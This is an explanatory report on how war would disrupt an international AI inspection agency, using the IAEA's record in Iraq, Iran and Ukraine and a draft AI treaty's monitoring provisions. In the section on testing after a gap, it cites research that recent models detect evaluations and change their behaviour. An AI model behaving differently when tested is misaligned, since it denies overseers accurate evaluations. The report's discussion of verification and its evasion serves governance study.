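Governments agreed only to talk to each other, and neither the United States nor China agreed to admit the other's inspectors. On 25 September the United States announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios.

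On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said that common standards would let a company be cautious without losing ground to its rivals, a disadvantage it had faced when it paused training of its most capable models in September. In 2023 it had proposed an international authority to enforce limits, but this time it asked other developers to make the same commitment.

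## How the wartime record bears on an AI agency

War would probably disrupt an AI agency more than it has disrupted the IAEA. After a gap in monitoring, inspectors could count a data centre's chips again, but they might never learn what models the chips had produced. Data centres are also easier to bomb than underground enrichment halls, although large ones are much easier for outsiders to find. No treaty has yet put inspectors in AI data centres, so these comparisons are mostly inferences from the nuclear cases. The attacks on data centres in the Persian Gulf in March 2026 are the main direct evidence.

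### Consent from the strongest states

The United States and China lead in AI, and both are nuclear-weapon states. Under the NPT they choose which of their civilian plants the IAEA may inspect. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper on veto powers in AI governance, points out that states with nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from referral and sanctions. An AI agreement would have to start with these states, so consent would probably be harder to get than it has been for the IAEA.

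The superpowers have accepted intrusive inspections when both sides got the same access. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) notes that under a 1987 treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

New START let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces, but this arrangement broke down during the war in Ukraine, even though the two countries were not fighting each other. In August 2022, Russia refused to let American inspectors return after a pause for the pandemic. Six months later, it suspended the treaty over Western support for Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, and the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish arms control institute, sees no successor in sight.

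The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be vulnerable in the same way, because it requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs on site. If the two countries went to war, each would presumably expel the other's inspectors, and no such run could then legally begin anywhere. Neither government would likely stop training military AI for lack of an enemy's approval.

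A neutral inspectorate would have a better chance of staying during a war, as the IAEA has at Zaporizhzhia. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose one for AI. They also want unusual computing activity to trigger challenge inspections automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country backed by a great power. With an automatic trigger, no government would have to make an accusation, but inspectors would still need whoever controls the site to let them in.

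### What a gap in monitoring would cost

A gap in inspections would do more harm to an AI agency than to the IAEA. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's physical inventory, which is slow and costly. Inspectors could recount chips after a gap, much as they could reweigh Iran's uranium cylinders, but the count would not show what the chips had been doing in the meantime.

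The table compares four gaps in nuclear inspections with the computation that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do in the same time. At half speed, the chips could complete about four training runs a day, each at the draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations.

| Gap in inspections | Length | What inspectors could recover | Prohibited-size runs possible in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1997 | 23 days | The basis for monitoring, in about two weeks | About 100 |
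| Iraq, 1980–81 | About two months | A full account of the reactor fuel | About 260 |
| Iran's bombed plants, from June 2025 | More than 17 months | Perhaps the uranium, but not the centrifuge count | About 2,200 |
| Iraq, 1998–2002 | Almost four years | Answers to most concerns, within three months | More than 6,000 |

A developer would more likely do a few very large runs than thousands of small ones. In 17 months these chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁷ operations, over 200 times the threshold for the EU's extra duties for AI models.

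AI also improves quickly. METR, an American research group, estimates the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It found that this length doubled about every four months in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, it would grow about sixteenfold in 17 months. At the slower pace METR found for 2019 to 2025 as a whole, doubling about every seven months, it would grow a little over fivefold.

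These figures indicate how out of date an inspection could be, but not how much progress a secret project would make. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. A system that handles tasks sixteen times as long is also not sixteen times as dangerous. The trend is based on models built by rich companies in peacetime, whereas a country under attack might lack the electricity to run its chips.

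The treaty's limits would become outdated too. Scher and colleagues assume that training methods improve fast enough that, after 17 months, a developer would need only about a fifth as many operations to reach the same capability. They acknowledge that a country that kept its chips and then defied the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

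A country could build a new site during such a gap. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one would take twelve. North Korea's first known centrifuge hall took about 19 months to build.

Testing a model after the gap would be less reliable than testing uranium. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. The agency might also have lost the people who knew how to do the tests, because it would have trouble keeping senior engineers through a year and a half with little to inspect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers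 may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

If inspectors left, monitoring devices could reduce the damage by continuing to record, as the cameras at Zaporizhzhia did when their data link failed in 2022. *Article VII* of the draft treaty published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and heat, and devices on the chips. But a bomb or a determined owner could destroy the devices along with their records.

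### Data centres as targets

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. According to Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), no country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime before. Accounts differ on what damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain. Kahn's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones or missiles struck it, while RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Later that month, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets, and American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* (2026).

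The data centres that Iran hit are large and fragile and have no air defences of their own, and Iran did not need an inspectors' register to find them. An article in The Conversation (2026) suggests that Iran may have hit them simply because it could. A register would matter more for sites that outsiders have not found, which hold most of the world's AI chips. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on AI and national power, compares the likely targeting of data centres to Cold War target lists of airfields and missile silos.

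Inspections could also show an enemy which sites to hit first. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that monitors might learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which facilities do national security work. Iran has a similar fear about inspections of its uranium, but the problem is probably worse for AI. Bombs that closed the tunnels at Isfahan may have left the uranium inside usable, whereas a direct hit on a data centre would wreck many of its chips. An attacker would gain more from knowing a data centre's location than from knowing where uranium is stored, although the attack would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

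Fear of a rival's progress could be a reason to attack. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether other countries might attack the United States to stop it from gaining overwhelming power through AI. They note that researchers disagree widely about how likely this is. An inspection report could either calm or confirm such fears.

The draft treaty would also make some findings easier to use as grounds for war. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and presumes that any unauthorised development in breach of its training limits aims to create it. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove motive, which they could rarely do. But when the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2025, Grossi could still explain that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. The head of an AI agency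 would have trouble making that distinction, because the draft would legally equate a serious breach with a dangerous intention.

### What outsiders could see

Outside observation is probably the only one of these problems that is easier to solve for AI, at least at large sites. The centrifuge hall that satellites missed at Yongbyon would have drawn roughly 90 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 100 megawatts, over a thousand times as much, and has to shed that energy as heat. Some designs might still be hard to spot. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal clusters on the seabed. It is still unclear whether anyone could build them on the scale needed to train leading models.

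Identifying what a data centre is doing would be at least as hard as identifying the work inside a closed enrichment hall. Daley points out that the same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and the military. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping AI chips apart from other computing, which would make electricity readings easier to interpret. They also suggest keeping the chips away from sensitive military sites, where inspectors might see military secrets. But in a war, governments would have good reason to move their most important chips onto protected bases.

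After the 2025 attacks on Iran, Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) observed that without inspectors, other countries would have to rely on their own intelligence. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* draws a related lesson for AI from Iraq and Iran, where intelligence agencies and whistleblowers helped the IAEA discover secret nuclear work. But the 2002 American estimate on Iraq shows how wrong intelligence can be when inspectors are absent.

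### Captured data centres and chip factories

The seizure of a data centre would probably be harder to deal with than Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Russia could not take the reactors away, but an army could remove a data centre's chips by lorry, since a server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg. The army could also copy any model it found. If the owner had wiped the disks before leaving, inspectors could not easily tell whether the army had already taken a copy.

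An AI agency might have a stronger legal position than the IAEA. Russia can argue that Ukraine's safeguards agreement does not bind it, and Russia's own agreement does not automatically cover the plant. Under Article IV of the draft AI treaty, each member promises both not to carry out prohibited training runs and not to permit them within its jurisdiction. A member that used captured chips for such a run would break the first promise regardless of who owned the building.

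Taiwan's chip factories would be the hardest case. China considers Taiwan part of its territory, so if it seized the factories it would presumably claim them as its own, as Russia claims Zaporizhzhia. Under the draft, China could also veto a challenge inspection there, a power Russia does not have on the IAEA's Board. But advanced chip factories depend on foreign machines, parts and technical support. Suppliers could withhold these, so a captured factory might soon produce far fewer chips.

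An AI agency could copy the IAEA's resident mission at Zaporizhzhia. A few people living at a captured site could check that the chips were still in their racks and report heavy electricity use. But they would be less likely than the IAEA to arrange truces for repairs. Both armies have reason to fear a nuclear accident at Zaporizhzhia, whereas a data centre that loses power just stops running, which may be what the enemy wants. A brief truce seems more likely for a task that helps both sides, such as evacuating the inspectors.

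### The case for partial inspection

Supporters of an AI agency can reply that partial inspection is better than none, and that the IAEA has managed to do some work in every war. In June 2025 Grossi said that "during a war, inspections are not possible", according to FDD's *‘As Soon as Possible’* (2025). His inspectors had stayed at a UN compound in Tehran throughout the bombing but had carried out no inspections. His statement was too strong as a general rule, because inspectors have worked in Ukraine since 2022 and visited Bushehr in September 2026, while the United States and Iran were still at war.

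Inspections done before a war keep some of their value. The records the IAEA had built up in Iraq by 1998 helped it challenge American claims within months of its return. Bombing cannot replace this knowledge. CFR's *Better Than Nothing Deals* argues that even an effective air campaign cannot destroy a programme as large as Iran's without ground troops.

An AI agency could also start small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that the IAEA's safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and expanded later. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the IAEA as one of the strongest precedents for binding AI rules. Neither argument depends on inspectors catching every violation.

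This is a good argument for having an agency, but visits are much less useful if the host chooses which sites to open. In 2026 Iran let inspectors return to Bushehr, where it had little to hide, but not to the plants that had held its enriched uranium. A country at war might similarly open a data centre that serves banks and keep its military cluster closed. Daley argues that inspectors who discover a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model still provide information, but too late for it to serve as a warning.

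### What a treaty would have to settle beforehand

Iran and the IAEA have spent more than a year arguing over questions that the standard safeguards agreement leaves open. Governments could answer at least five of them before signing an AI treaty.

The drafters of an AI treaty would first have to decide which duties continue in wartime. A country under attack might have good reason to postpone an inspection, but it could still update its chip register and report what it had lost. The treaty could list these duties separately and require a country to name the particular site and danger when claiming an exception. It would also have to specify whether the training limits still apply when a member is fighting for its survival. If they do not, a country at war could in effect leave the treaty without notice. Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, based on the fastest construction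 time for a data centre, while the NPT requires three months.

The treaty could make whichever country controls a captured data centre responsible for admitting inspectors, and could specify that this had no effect on who owned the site. That country should have no veto over the inspection. The original owner would have to report the loss at once, as Ukraine did after Russia took Chornobyl and Zaporizhzhia.

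Inspectors need a right to leave when they are in danger, and both sides need to know what happens to the chips after they leave. One option is to switch the chips off and seal them, much as the IAEA seals a reactor core. Outsiders could then check large sites for signs of heat and power use. Finke mentions a stronger arrangement, discussed by other researchers, in which countries could halt each other's AI development by withholding a digital key. Governments would not want an enemy to have that power in a war, so they would probably try to disable the digital locks beforehand. The treaty should also set a date for inspectors to return once the danger has passed. Otherwise a safety withdrawal could become indefinite, as it nearly has at Iran's bombed plants.

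The register and the inspection results would need protection from governments as well as hackers. Daley proposes that monitoring systems reveal only whether a country is complying, and that the country be able to check what information the systems collected, kept and passed on. A country could also encrypt its register before submitting it and release the details of one site at a time, which would commit it to a list without revealing every address. India and Pakistan combine their annual lists of nuclear sites with a promise not to attack them, and AI powers could do the same. But Patell and Guest warn that even promises that require sacrifices may fail to reassure a rival if the gains from breaking them are large enough.

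Finally, the treaty would need a procedure for rebuilding the record after a gap. Schiff (2026) argues in *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* that negotiators must establish the state of Iran's programme before they can reach an effective agreement. For AI, that would mean counting the chips, recovering whatever the monitoring devices had stored, and questioning staff before they moved to other jobs. The treaty would also have to settle what inspectors should conclude from missing logs, because a bomb fire and a deliberate deletion could leave the same gap. The most contentious question would probably be what to do about models a country had trained while inspectors were away. An amnesty for declared models would encourage honesty, but it would let the country keep what it had gained by breaking the rules during the war.
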